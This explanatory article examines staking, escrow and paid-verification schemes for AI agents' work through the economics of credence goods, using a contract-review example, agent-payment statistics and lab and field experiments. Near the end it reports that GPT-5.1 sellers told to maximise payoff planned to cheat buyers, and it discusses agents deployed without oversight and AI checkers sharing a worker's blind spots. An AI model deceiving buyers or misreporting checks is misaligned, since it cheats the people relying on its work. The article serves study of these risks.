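# Staking and verification markets for the work of AI agents, and verification as a credence good

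## What is being checked when an AI agent sells its work?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It can search, write files, run code, call other services and, if its operator allows it, spend money. The operator is the person or firm that runs the agent and owns its money. People and firms now sell the work of such agents, and some of the buyers are themselves agents. Buyers often cannot tell whether the work is right. Under one family of proposals, the operator or a third party who checks the work deposits money and loses it if the work turns out to be wrong. Buyers had this problem long before AI. Economists use the term "credence goods" for purchases such as car repairs and medical treatment, whose quality customers may be unable to judge even after using them.

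Suppose a small firm is about to sign a two-year supply contract, and its planning agent pays another agent $10 to review the contract and summarise the terms on renewal and cancellation. The summary is clear and confident, but it wrongly states that the contract lapses after two years. A schedule at the back renews it for a third year, at $5,000, unless the firm gives notice 90 days before the end of the second. The possible loss is 500 times the price of the work, so a full refund would cover only 0.2% of it.

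### Three questions about one review

A person who sets out to verify this output (the piece of work an agent delivers, here the summary) could be asking any of these:

1. Did the operator run the agreed computation, for example the promised model on the full text?
2. Is the output correct, in that the summary states what the contract provides?
3. Did the output serve the buyer's purpose?

Suppose the operator promised that a particular large model would read all forty pages, and ran exactly that. A technical proof could confirm it, or a stranger could run the same model on the same text and compare the results. The summary is still wrong, because the model overlooked the schedule. A second run may reproduce the mistake, and a scheme that only compares runs would then count the match as confirmation.

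Now suppose the summary is right about renewal and cancellation, the only terms the planning agent asked about, but the firm's main risk is an exclusivity clause with a $5,000 penalty for buying from a supplier it already uses. The firm signs and has to pay the penalty, even though every sentence in the review is correct.

Work can also fail on an earlier question and pass on a later one. An operator may quietly substitute a cheaper model that happens to read the contract correctly, so the buyer does not get the computation it paid for but loses nothing by it on this job. A summary can misstate a clause and still serve the buyer's purpose if that clause never comes into play. Each question therefore has to be answered separately, with different evidence. The evidence about the computation is on the operator's machines. Judging correctness requires the contract's text and somebody with the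 legal skill to read it. Judging whether the work serves the buyer's purpose requires knowledge of the firm's plans and its other agreements, much of which the planning agent may never have passed on.

ADRP, a dispute protocol posted in 2026 as an individual draft with the IETF, the internet's main standards body, makes the same distinction. It separates cryptographic disputes, which code can settle from a record of what the agent did, from semantic disputes, which concern whether those actions met the buyer's intent. Under the draft, code can settle a semantic dispute only against acceptance criteria that the buyer wrote in advance in machine-readable form. If the criteria are missing or too vague, the dispute goes to arbitration. For the contract review, such a criterion might be "lists every clause that extends the term", which a review could meet while still missing the exclusivity clause.

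*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard for registries of agents' identities, reputations and checked work. One option it offers is to have validators stake money and rerun the job. Rerunning the job checks the computation, but whether it reveals anything about correctness depends on how often a faithful run gives a right answer.

### One sale under a staking scheme

Many of the proposals use a blockchain, which is a shared ledger of balances and payments. Many computers keep copies of the ledger and update it by common rules, so no single firm can rewrite it. The ledger can also store small programs, called smart contracts, that hold money and release it when stated conditions are met. A smart contract has no access to the outside world, so it can act on a message that the review was wrong but cannot check the review itself.

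An account on the ledger is little more than a pair of cryptographic keys, and anyone can generate a thousand of them in seconds at almost no cost. Accounts that one party controls but presents as independent are called Sybil identities. They make it easy for that party to abandon a bad reputation or vote many times, and requiring a deposit is one way to make each account cost something. A bank or an online marketplace could hold the same deposits, so the economics don't require a blockchain. The ledger appeals to designers because two operators who have never met can use it without agreeing on a bank or a court.

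To buy the contract review, the planning agent would post the task, with a deadline and a description of what the review must contain, and send the fee (F, here $10) to an escrow program, where neither side can take it until the conditions for its release are met. The reviewing agent's operator would then accept the job and lock a stake (S, say $100) in the same program, which it would lose if a claim it backs with that money proves false.

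The operator now chooses how careful a review to run, and the buyer cannot see that choice. A careful review, with a second pass over the schedules, might cost $5 in computing and a hasty one $1. The $4 difference is the effort saved (e), and it is the operator's only incentive to be hasty on this job. The agent then delivers its summary. Because the ledger is public, usually only a digital fingerprint of the file goes on it, and the file itself is sent privately.

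Delivery opens the challenge window, perhaps 48 hours long, in which anyone may dispute the output before it becomes final. A challenger normally has to put down some money too, to discourage frivolous disputes. The dispute then goes to the procedure the scheme has named, which may be a repeat of the computation, a single judge, or a panel vote. If the operator loses, the buyer gets the $10 back and the program takes all or part of the $100 stake, which is called slashing. The scheme may give part of the slashed money to the challenger as a reward. If the operator wins or nobody objects, the program releases the fee and the stake to the operator.

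Two features of the example weaken this procedure. First, anyone may dispute the review, but the supply contract is confidential, so only the few parties who can read both documents are in a position to do so. Second, ground truth, the later fact that settles whether an output was correct, arrives when the firm tries to leave after two years and the supplier points to the schedule, almost two years after the dispute window closed. A false review that nobody disputes within 48 hours leaves the same entries on the ledger as a true one. The operator's incentives depend on the detection probability (d), the chance that someone finds a wrong output to be wrong in time for the penalty.

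Actual designs leave out parts of this sequence. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for jobs between agents, specifies the escrow and the submission of work, and has one evaluator decide the outcome. The buyer names the evaluator when creating the job. The evaluator's verdict is final, and the basic design has no seller's stake or challenge window. The draft does recommend reputation or staking for high-value jobs, because a malicious evaluator could otherwise approve or reject work as it pleased.

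The rules for what happens when someone fails to act matter a good deal. Under ERC-8183, if the evaluator has done nothing by the deadline, the money returns to the buyer even if the seller has delivered. The draft also lets the buyer serve as evaluator, so a buyer could read the review, let the deadline pass and take the $10 back. The ADRP draft posted with the IETF (2026) has the opposite default and treats silence as approval. It uses no stake and relies on a filing fee to deter spam. Its default protects an honest reviewer from an idle buyer, but it leaves the firm in the example with no remedy under the protocol, because the firm has no reason to complain until long after its silence has counted as approval.

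### Checking as a separate trade

All of these designs need someone to check the output, and checking costs money. In a verification market, people buy, sell or earn rewards for checking separately from the work being checked. A verifier is the person, firm or agent paid for the checking. The planning agent could pay a second agent $3 to read the supply contract from scratch. A marketplace could give its evaluators a share of every fee. A staking scheme could use the slashed stake to pay only those verifiers who expose an error.

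These ways of paying reward different things. The sample code that Crapis and colleagues published with their standard includes an optional evaluator's fee, which the program pays when the evaluator approves a job. If the evaluator rejects the job, the whole budget goes back to the buyer. With a 5% fee, the evaluator of the $10 review would earn 50 cents for approving it and nothing for rejecting it. This gives evaluators a reason to approve too many jobs even if no one bribes them. Paying only for exposed errors has the reverse problem, because a verifier can work for a long time without earning anything when errors are rare.

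Verifiers can be dishonest as well as idle, so some designers want them to put up stakes of their own. A contributor to the public discussion of *ERC-8183* argued that a minimum stake and a waiting period make throwaway evaluator accounts expensive, and that random assignment, weighted by stake, stops a buyer from picking a friendly evaluator. The contributor added that an evaluator must stand to lose more than it could gain from corruption. A $5 bond would not keep an evaluator honest if a seller with many bad reviews to pass could offer $50.

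Commercial versions are recent. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace on 30 June 2026 where agents hire and pay one another, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Escrow and dispute resolution were planned but not yet available when *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* described the product. A directory entry for OKX's task software, Claude Marketplaces' *Okx Agent Task*, describes a full cycle from posting to dispute, in which evaluator agents submit sealed votes and reveal them afterwards so that late voters cannot copy early ones.

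### How much agents trade with one another

Most of the trade that outsiders can measure runs over x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A server answers a request with a price. The buying program signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar. An intermediary, called the facilitator, then records the payment on a blockchain and covers the transaction fee. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million payments by the third quarter of 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. Over 87% were for less than 10 cents. Agents can use such payments to buy current data, help from a more capable model, or an automated scan of code for security flaws.

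The number of x402 payments is a poor measure of trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, made between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circled inside a closed group. Another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. Ling and colleagues did not call this second group fraudulent, since a platform that keeps its customers' wallets and moves money among them would leave the same trace. They could only place independent trade between $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached a service in the public catalogue, and $20.3 million, the most that was not provably fictitious. Reproducing all the payments would cost about $356,000, which the facilitators would pay because they cover transaction costs.

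An independent payment may still come from an ordinary script with no AI in it. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-intelligence firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) examined $52.7 million in x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge excluded self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which removed about half the total, close to the share of value that Ling and colleagues found fictitious by a different method. Of the remaining $25.6 million, between 0.6% and 7.5% (roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million) looked like spending by agents. Hodge estimated the current flow at $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The tests may undercount agents because they classify a payer that always buys one service at one price as a script, and many agents have a single purpose.

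Other totals differ mainly in which payments they include. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* counted 109.6 million payments, worth $15.0 million, up to 21 April 2026, after removing the wash trading and testing that its analysts had identified. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.64 million payments on Base over 30 days in the summer of 2026, worth $639,049, or about five cents each. The data vendor Bitquery found $2.59 billion in technically similar payments for August 2026 alone, but 90% of the dollars moved on Arbitrum, a blockchain that carried under 2% of the payments. The large average size of the Arbitrum payments suggests that people were moving their savings around. All of these figures also exclude whatever operators sell by card or invoice, which is not recorded on a public ledger, so they cannot serve as an estimate of everything agents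 buy and sell.

Counts of registered agents are an even weaker guide, because registering an agent takes only a ledger entry and the agent doesn't have to work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports about 173,000 agents registered under ERC-8004 on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file with at least one service address, or about 12,000 agents in total. Even a listed service may not work. When Ling and colleagues contacted 910 hosts that advertised paid services on Base, 52% returned a working request for payment.

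Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registrations on 26 networks by 3 August. They found fewer on Base than Xiong and colleagues had found in May, so the raw totals depend on the counting method. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a live tracking site, showed 1.68 million registrations around the end of October, of which only 12% had a readable description. The same site listed 413,569 jobs between agents on Base and about $1.0 million settled between agents since its records began. If the two figures cover the same jobs, the average job was worth around $2.40.

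The visible trade therefore consists mostly of calls that cost a few cents. A buyer who gets a bad answer loses little and can try another seller. Stakes and paid checks matter far more for work like the $10 review, where a mistake costs much more than the fee and may stay hidden for years. The agent markets have very little history with such work. Xiong and colleagues found that the ERC-8004 registry for independent checks of agents' work had no confirmed deployment on any main network during the period they studied.

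## In what sense is verification a credence good?

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only through use. Clothes are a common example of a search good, and wine of an experience good. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added a third class, credence goods, whose qualities may stay hidden even after use.

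Nelson's distinction applies to the qualities of a product, and a single product can have search, experience and credence qualities. The firm that buys the $10 contract review knows the price before paying and learns whether the summary is clear by reading it, but it may never learn whether the reviewer missed a clause.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that economists have used the term in two senses. In the first, buyers can see how well things turned out but do not know what they needed. A driver whose car runs again, for example, cannot tell whether the old part was faulty. In the second, buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with organic food or electricity from low-emission plants. The first sense applies when a buyer cannot tell how closely somebody had to read the contract, and the second when a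 buyer cannot tell whether an operator ran the promised model.

Some buyers know in advance how much checking a job needs, some find out afterwards, and some never do. Someone who orders a table of the fifty US states and their postal codes knows that checking fifty entries is enough. A firm whose billing script crashes on 29 February learns from the failure that somebody should have tested leap years. A firm that stays out of a foreign market because of an agent's report never observes what it would have earned there, so it never learns whether it should have paid for a second analysis. On a strict reading of Darby and Karni, only this last purchase is a credence good. Whether the contract review is one depends on what the firm does later. It will discover the mistake if it tries to leave after two years, but probably won't if it is content to stay for a third.

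### Three frauds and two rules

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, built a model that reproduces most of the earlier results on credence goods. A customer has either a minor problem or, with probability h, a major one, and does not know which. An expert finds out by making a diagnosis and then provides a cheap or an expensive treatment. The expensive treatment fixes both problems and the cheap one fixes only the minor problem. The customer gains v if the treatment works and nothing if it fails:

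| | Customer needs the cheap treatment | Customer needs the expensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Customer gets the cheap treatment | v | 0 |
| Customer gets the expensive treatment | v | v |

The customer is satisfied in three of the four cases. Undertreatment, in the top right cell, is the only mistake the customer notices, because the car still won't start. Overtreatment, in the bottom left, wastes the difference in cost without the customer noticing. Overcharging means billing for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. At first it only moves money from the customer to the seller, but customers who fear it may put off repairs they need.

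Such fraud seems to depend on what the buyer knows. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

Two rules limit how a seller can cheat. Liability requires the seller to solve the customer's problem, which rules out undertreatment. Verifiability lets the customer see which treatment the seller gave, for instance because the mechanic hands over the old part, which rules out overcharging. It does not mean that anyone has checked whether the treatment was the right one. With liability alone, a dishonest mechanic does the minor repair and bills for the major one, since doing the major repair would add to the garage's costs. With verifiability alone, the mechanic sells whichever repair has the larger markup.

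Dulleck and Kerschbamer's main result is that either rule can be enough to make the market work. Under verifiability, the market works when the operator earns the same markup on each service. Suppose a light contract review costs an operator $1 and a deep one $5. At prices of $4 and $8, the operator earns $3 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. If the deep review sells for $10 instead, its markup rises to $5 and every customer gets a deep review. If it sells for $7, its markup falls to $2 and every customer gets a light one.

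Buyers who know the costs can infer from the prices which review the seller will favor, and they will pay less if they expect the wrong one. Suppose an adequate review is worth $20 to the buyer, a quarter of contracts need the deep review, and diagnosis is free. A monopolist earns the most, $18 per customer, by charging equal markups, which give it no reason to sell the wrong review. It earns $15 with prices that lead it to sell only deep reviews and $14 with prices that lead it to sell only light ones. With several sellers, competition pushes the equal markup down to zero.

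The result holds only if buyers are alike, accept treatment from whoever made the diagnosis, and know what each treatment costs the seller, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call a very strong assumption. A buyer of AI work would have to know what the computing for a light or a deep review costs on a given day. Agents may also be poor at inferring sellers' incentives from their markups. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, found that buyers run by GPT-5.1 looked at price levels instead. People in laboratory experiments did not follow the theory closely either, and Dulleck and colleagues found that verifiability had at best a minor effect.

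### The output and the check

An agent's output is a credence good to the extent that its errors stay hidden. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, give as examples an answer with invented citations and a program that fails only in rare cases. They place AI services between the standard classes of goods because buyers can easily observe price and speed but can observe reliability only imperfectly, even after use.

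Hiring a verifier adds a second credence good. The buyer still doesn't know how much checking the contract needed, and now also has to take the verifier's work on trust. If the verifier finds the schedule that renews the contract, the buyer can turn to the page and see it. If the verifier reports finding nothing, the buyer has no page to check, and a verifier that never opened the file can send the same report as a careful one.

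All three frauds have a counterpart in checking:

| Fraud | In the output | In the check |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | A hasty reading of a contract that needed a close one | A skim that misses a subtle error, followed by a clean report |
| Overtreatment | A forty-page analysis of a standard one-page form | Three models and a lawyer reread the same form |
| Overcharging | Billing for a large model after running a small one | Billing for a full second reading after a skim |

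Undertreatment is harder to notice in verification than in car repair. A car that needed a new engine but got an oil change does not run, whereas an output that nobody checked is usually fine. Suppose 2% of outputs contain a serious error and only 30% of missed errors ever surface. A verifier who approves everything without checking will approve an error that later surfaces in 0.6% of jobs. For a careful verifier who catches 80% of errors, the rate is 0.12%. The first rate is five times the second, but a buyer would need hundreds of jobs to see the difference.

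Even a visible failure proves little about the verifier. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, observes that a wisdom tooth may hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so toothache doesn't prove neglect. Careful verifiers also miss errors. If one verifier in five is idle and the rest catch 80% of errors, there is a 56% chance that an error found after a clean report was missed by an idle verifier, so a buyer who dismissed the verifier after every such error would dismiss a careful one almost half the time.

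One objection to calling all this a credence-good problem is that part of it is ordinary shirking, which would exist even if the buyer knew exactly how much checking the job needed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer leave hidden effort out of their model because they regard it as less specific to credence goods. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. With a reliable log of the pages the verifier read, the buyer could catch a verifier that approved the review without reading it, but could not tell from the log whether one reading was enough.

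### Why buyers purchase too little checking

Let p be the share of outputs with a serious error, L the loss if the buyer acts on one, and d the detection probability, here the share of errors that the check catches in time. If catching an error avoids the whole loss and the check raises no false alarms, a check that costs c is worth buying when

p × d × L > c.

With p = 2%, d = 80% and L = $5,000, the check is worth $80. A buyer who believes that p is only 0.2% values it at $8 and turns it down at $20, giving up an expected gain of $60. If a call costs five cents and can do at most five cents of damage, checking it is worth less than a tenth of a cent at the original p and d, so the lack of paid checking in most of the visible agent trade may be rational.

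Buyers are slow to correct a wrong belief about p from experience. With an error rate of 2%, 36% of buyers encounter no errors in their first 50 tasks. If only 30% of errors surface, 74% of buyers notice none in those 50 tasks.

Such a clean record should reassure buyers only slightly. Suppose a buyer initially thinks error rates of 2% and 0.2% are equally likely, and knows that most errors stay hidden. After 50 tasks without a visible error, the buyer should still give the higher rate a probability of 43%. The check is then worth about $39, so it is still worth buying at $20. Buyers will undervalue the check if they were confident from the start that errors are rare, or if they take "no error noticed" to mean "no error".

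Doubt about the verifier also lowers what buyers will pay. If half of all verifiers do no checking, a check by an unknown verifier catches 40% of errors on average and is worth $40, even though a careful check is worth $80. Careful verifiers whose costs exceed $40 cannot find customers and leave, which lowers the average further. Economists call this unravelling the market for lemons.

Cheaper verification can leave buyers no better off, because the seller can adjust its prices. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models an expert who sets prices, learns the customer's problem and recommends a treatment, which the customer can then pay to verify. Customers gain nothing when verification is prohibitively expensive, because they protect themselves by wastefully turning down treatment. They also gain nothing when verification is free, because the expert's prices absorb the entire benefit. Both sides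 gain over a range of costs in between. The model has a single expert with power over prices, so the result may not apply well to a marketplace with many competing agents.

### Cheap production and costly checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply the problem to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that AI lowers the cost of producing work much faster than the cost of checking it, and that human checking capacity therefore becomes the limit on growth.

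In their model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to check. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is an expert's wage times the delay before the outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. That delay is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Firms automate a task when a machine can do it for less than a worker's wage, and they can afford to check it when checking costs less than the verification budget, which is the most anyone will pay for safety on that task.

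These two thresholds divide tasks into four zones. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to check are in the safe industrial zone. Those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check are in the runaway risk zone, where firms have a reason to use agents without oversight. Work that machines cannot yet do cheaply is in the human artisan zone if people can check it, and in the pure tacit zone if they can't.

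As computing power grows without limit, the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply approaches 100%. The share that people can check does not grow with computing power, and it may shrink because experts gain experience from routine work, which agents take over first. In the simplest version of the model, the long-run stock of experience is proportional to the hours people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If those hours halve, experience eventually halves, and at a constant wage the cost of checking each task doubles.

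Catalini and colleagues also explain why firms would check too little even if they knew their error rates. A firm pays the full cost of its own checking, but other firms benefit from the resulting tools and precedents, and other people bear part of the harm when it skips a check. The firm's verification budget is close to its own estimate of p × d × L, which leaves out losses that fall on others. When verification is a credence good, the budget may also be too low because the buyer has misjudged the error rate, p.

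The formula for the cost of checking is open to question. It assigns a high cost to any check that can be confirmed only much later, on the grounds that the verifier stays responsible for the result until then. But the text of the supply contract is available on the first day, and a good lawyer can find the renewal schedule long before it takes effect. The two-year wait matters more for learning whether the review served the firm than for learning whether it was correct. Catalini and colleagues let experience shorten the effective delay, but their model still treats reading time and waiting time as a single quantity. They also do not estimate the size of the runaway risk zone, whose growth follows from their assumption that computing can expand without limit but human experience cannot.

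Much then depends on whether AI can do the checking. Catalini and colleagues call the idea that it can an illusion, because a checker that shares the worker's blind spots will approve the worker's mistakes. If the second agent in the contract example runs on the same model as the first and catches only 20% of its errors instead of 80%, the check is worth $20 instead of $80, but the buyer sees the same clean report. Catalini and colleagues assume that the penalty for shared errors is large but do not measure it.

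Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, expects AI checking to work much better. He argues that language models may be relatively better as referees than as authors, and that documents will carry checklists showing that several models have confirmed the facts are accurate and the argument is consistent. Credentials would then matter less, since an unknown author could show that the work is good. This is a prediction, supported by two quickly sketched models. The value of d for one model checking another has to be measured, and neither argument gives it.

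### When few buyers understand the certificate

An honest certificate does not guarantee a market for good work. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, two AI providers each choose between a low-quality and a high-quality system. The better system makes fewer errors but is slower, costs more to run and requires a fixed investment. A provider that chooses it can buy a certificate of quality, such as an audit or a standardised evaluation. Certificates are always truthful, but only some users understand them, and the rest choose by price, speed and familiarity. A provider has to spend more to make its certificate clear to more users.

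A provider can gain much less from upgrading to a better system than users and providers gain together. Suppose the better system saves each user $3 in errors, but its slowness costs the user 30 cents and running it costs the provider an extra 30 cents. When both providers sell the worse system, each earns 50 cents per user in the market. One user in five recognises the better system without help, and the most profitable certificate raises that share only to 24%. The first provider to upgrade would then earn 52 cents per user in the market, after paying for the certificate but before deducting its investment. It gains two cents, while users and providers together gain about $1.23.

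If an upgrade costs between roughly 4 cents and $1.23 per user, both providers therefore keep selling the worse system, although one upgrade would make the market as a whole better off. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. If every user recognised the better system, the upgrade would bring its provider an extra $1.12 per user, and most of the trap would disappear.

The trap arises because users who ignore the certificate will not pay in advance for fewer errors, even though they benefit from them if they happen to choose the better system. In the model, liability makes poor quality more expensive to supply whether or not users understand anything about it.

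Zhang and colleagues assume that the certifier does its job. An idle or corrupt certifier would make matters worse, because even the users who read certificates would have reason to discount them. The providers in their model do not diagnose each customer's needs, so what they sell is a credence good more like organic food than car repair. The model fits the choice between two general-purpose AI models better than the purchase of a single contract review.

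### Work that buyers can check for themselves

For some kinds of work, verification is not a credence good. The clearest case is a machine-checked proof. A mathematician or an AI model writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean tests every step against fixed rules of logic. The buyer can run the program without having to trust the author or a hired verifier. An invalid step fails the test, so d is effectively 100%, and the check usually costs very little. Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification, meaning that the buyer can confirm the answer without understanding how the machine found it.

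The buyer still has to read the statement of the theorem. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person has to decide whether that is the statement the buyer wanted. This is normally a far smaller job than reading the proof, though it takes some knowledge of the subject. A buyer without that knowledge still has to rely on an expert for this step.

Code can come close to the same standard when the tests cover every case. A function that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255 has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can check the result for every one in well under a second. Complete testing soon becomes impossible as the inputs grow. Two 64-bit numbers allow more than 10^38 combinations, so the tester has to choose a sample. A program that fails on 0.3% of inputs still has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests drawn at random. Random tests are also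 a poor way to find a fault that appears only on 29 February.

Cunningham therefore considers it easy to verify that code passes a specific test and hard to verify that it fulfils a specification. The buyer can see that the program passed, but someone had to decide which tests to write. If the coding agent wrote them, it may have left out the same cases in the tests as in the program. The buyer then has to take on trust how many tests the program needed, much as a driver accepts a mechanic's word that the brakes were worn.

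## Which remedies for credence goods work in experiments?

In theory, either liability or verifiability alone can make a market for credence goods work. Economists have tested both rules in a small artificial market where students play the buyers and sellers for money. In the newest versions, language models play one or both roles.

### The laboratory market

Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and does not know which. A solution is worth 10. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only a small problem, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves either. Sellers first post a whole-number price for each treatment. Each buyer then either chooses a seller or stays out of the market and keeps 1.6. A buyer who enters must accept the treatment and pay the bill. The seller learns the buyer's problem at no cost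 and without error.

If all four buyers enter and get the right treatment, the average treatment costs 4, so each sale adds 10 − 4 = 6 and the four sales add 24. If all four stay out, they have 6.4 in total.

Erlei and Meub derive what selfish players would do under each rule. With no rule, a seller gives every buyer the cheap treatment, which leaves every big problem unsolved, and bills every buyer for the expensive one. At a price of p, the buyer has an even chance of a solution worth 10 and expects to earn 5 − p. Buying beats staying out only if p is 3 or less. A price of 2 would only cover the seller's costs, so competition lowers the price only to 3. Each buyer then earns 2 on average and the seller earns 1 per buyer, so the total for four buyers is 4 × 3 = 12.

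Under verifiability, the seller has to bill for the treatment it gave, so it gives the one with the larger markup. A seller who wants to earn at least 1 per customer has three ways to set prices:

| Posted prices | Treatment the seller gives | Buyer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap 3, expensive below 7 | Always the cheap one | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Cheap below 3, expensive 7 | Always the expensive one | 10 − 7 = 3 |
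| Cheap 3, expensive 7 | Whichever the buyer needs | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Buyers who understand this all go to a seller with prices of 3 and 7. That seller earns the same markup of 1 on either treatment, so if sellers don't cheat when they have nothing to gain from it, buyers can trust the seller without knowing anything about its character. The total is 4 × (5 + 1) = 24.

Under liability, the seller must solve the problem but can still charge p, the price of the expensive treatment, every time. The buyer expects to earn 10 − p and the seller's costs average 4, so competition brings p down to 5. Each buyer again earns 5 and each seller 1 on average, for a market total of 24. Overcharging does not reduce this total, and the price of 5 already takes it into account.

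### How people played it

Dulleck and colleagues ran this market with 936 students over 16 rounds. They switched four features on and off in every combination. Two were liability and verifiability. The third, reputation, let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before. The fourth, competition, let buyers choose among four sellers, where otherwise the computer paired each buyer with one. Sellers who made no sale also received 1.6. In the paired version, selfish players should therefore not trade at all without a rule, and should realise every possible gain under either rule. The results for liability came close to this prediction, and those for verifiability did not:

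| Paired buyers and sellers | No rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Big problems undertreated | 53% | 60% | impossible | impossible |
| Overcharging | 88% | impossible | 75% | impossible |
| Possible gains realised | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |

The last row counts only gains over what everyone would have earned by staying out of the market. Without liability, buyers earned about 1.0 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out. With liability alone, they earned 2.1 despite paying higher prices.

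Verifiability failed partly because it needs prices with equal markups, and sellers rarely posted them. Only about 4% of price pairs qualified. The most popular pair was 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which looks fair because an honest seller and the buyer earn the same amount, 4 each for a small problem and 2 each for a big one. But the seller earns 2 more on the cheap treatment and so has a reason to undertreat.

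Equal markups did not guarantee honesty either. Sellers who posted them overtreated 40% of small problems. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 from either treatment, while a buyer with a small problem earns 6 from the cheap treatment and 2 from the expensive one. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some sellers dislike earning less than the buyer, and at these prices they can avoid it by overtreating, without reducing their own earnings.

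The conclusion that verifiability has at best a minor effect fits the paired markets better than the competitive ones. When buyers could choose their seller, verifiability raised the realised gains from 13% with no rule to 34%. When buyers could also recognise sellers, it raised them from 14% to 46%. Liability alone had a larger effect, with realised gains of 92% under competition.

Reputation mostly made buyers more trusting. In the paired market with no rule, it raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 63%. Overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but sellers still undertreated 56% of big problems. Buyers knew only their own history with a seller and did not see some of the cheating. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers noticed every instance of cheating and reputation had a large effect.

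In the paired market, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, even though no rule stopped them from cheating in any of them.

### Fraud by real sellers

Field experiments show how often working experts cheat when they don't know that anyone is watching. In *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas 2013), undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides in Athens, posing as locals, as Greeks from out of town or as foreigners. Drivers rarely took locals on detours, and the detours for the other two groups were about twice as long on average. About 20% of foreigners paid more than the correct fare for the ride, compared with around 5% of Greek passengers, who presumably knew the tariff. Most drivers were honest.

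In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent one test patient to 180 dental practices in Switzerland. He had a superficial cavity, which national guidelines say to brush and check again in a year, according to The Journalist's Resource. Of the dentists, 28% recommended treatment he did not need. The local density of dentists made no significant difference, but dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to recommend unnecessary treatment. The evidence on competition is mixed, since Rasch and Waibel found that German garages had less incentive to overcharge where competition was stronger.

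Sellers also charge more when somebody else is paying. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter had undercover customers take computers with the same planted fault, a bad memory module, to 61 Austrian repair shops. Half of the customers said they were insured (Boing Boing, *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance*, 2016). Repairs cost 80% more when the shop knew that an insurer would pay, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. In a second taxi experiment, Sutter and co-authors had some passengers mention that their employer would reimburse them, and these passengers were about 13% more likely to pay too much. Sellers may also overcharge an agent that spends its owner's money if they expect the owner not to read the bills.

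These studies varied what the seller believed about the buyer. They are evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but they do not test liability or verifiability, because none of them imposed either rule. The frauds also differ, since students mostly undertreated and the dentists overtreated. Dulleck and colleagues point to features of medicine that their market lacked: prices that the seller does not set, insurers who pay the bill, and diagnoses that can be wrong.

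### Language models on both sides

Erlei and Meub put copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in all eight roles. They ran 600 markets that lasted a single round, 50 for each combination of three rules and four versions of the seller's prompt. One version gave the seller no objective. The others told it to maximise its own payoff, to care only about fairness between itself and the buyer, or to maximise the two payoffs combined. Buyers saw the prices but not the prompt. The share of buyers who entered was nearly always all or nothing:

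| Objective in the seller's prompt | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Own payoff | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fairness | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Combined payoff | almost 100% | 100% | 100% |

The verifiability column shows that these buyers read incentives badly. Sellers with no objective charged 4 and 7 on average, which makes the cheap treatment more profitable. A buyer should therefore expect 5 − 4 = 1 and stay out, but every buyer entered. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged 5 and 9, with equal markups. No buyer entered, although an honest seller at those prices would leave the buyer with 3 on average. The buyers were lucky to stay out, because these sellers planned to cheat even though honesty would not have lowered their payoff.

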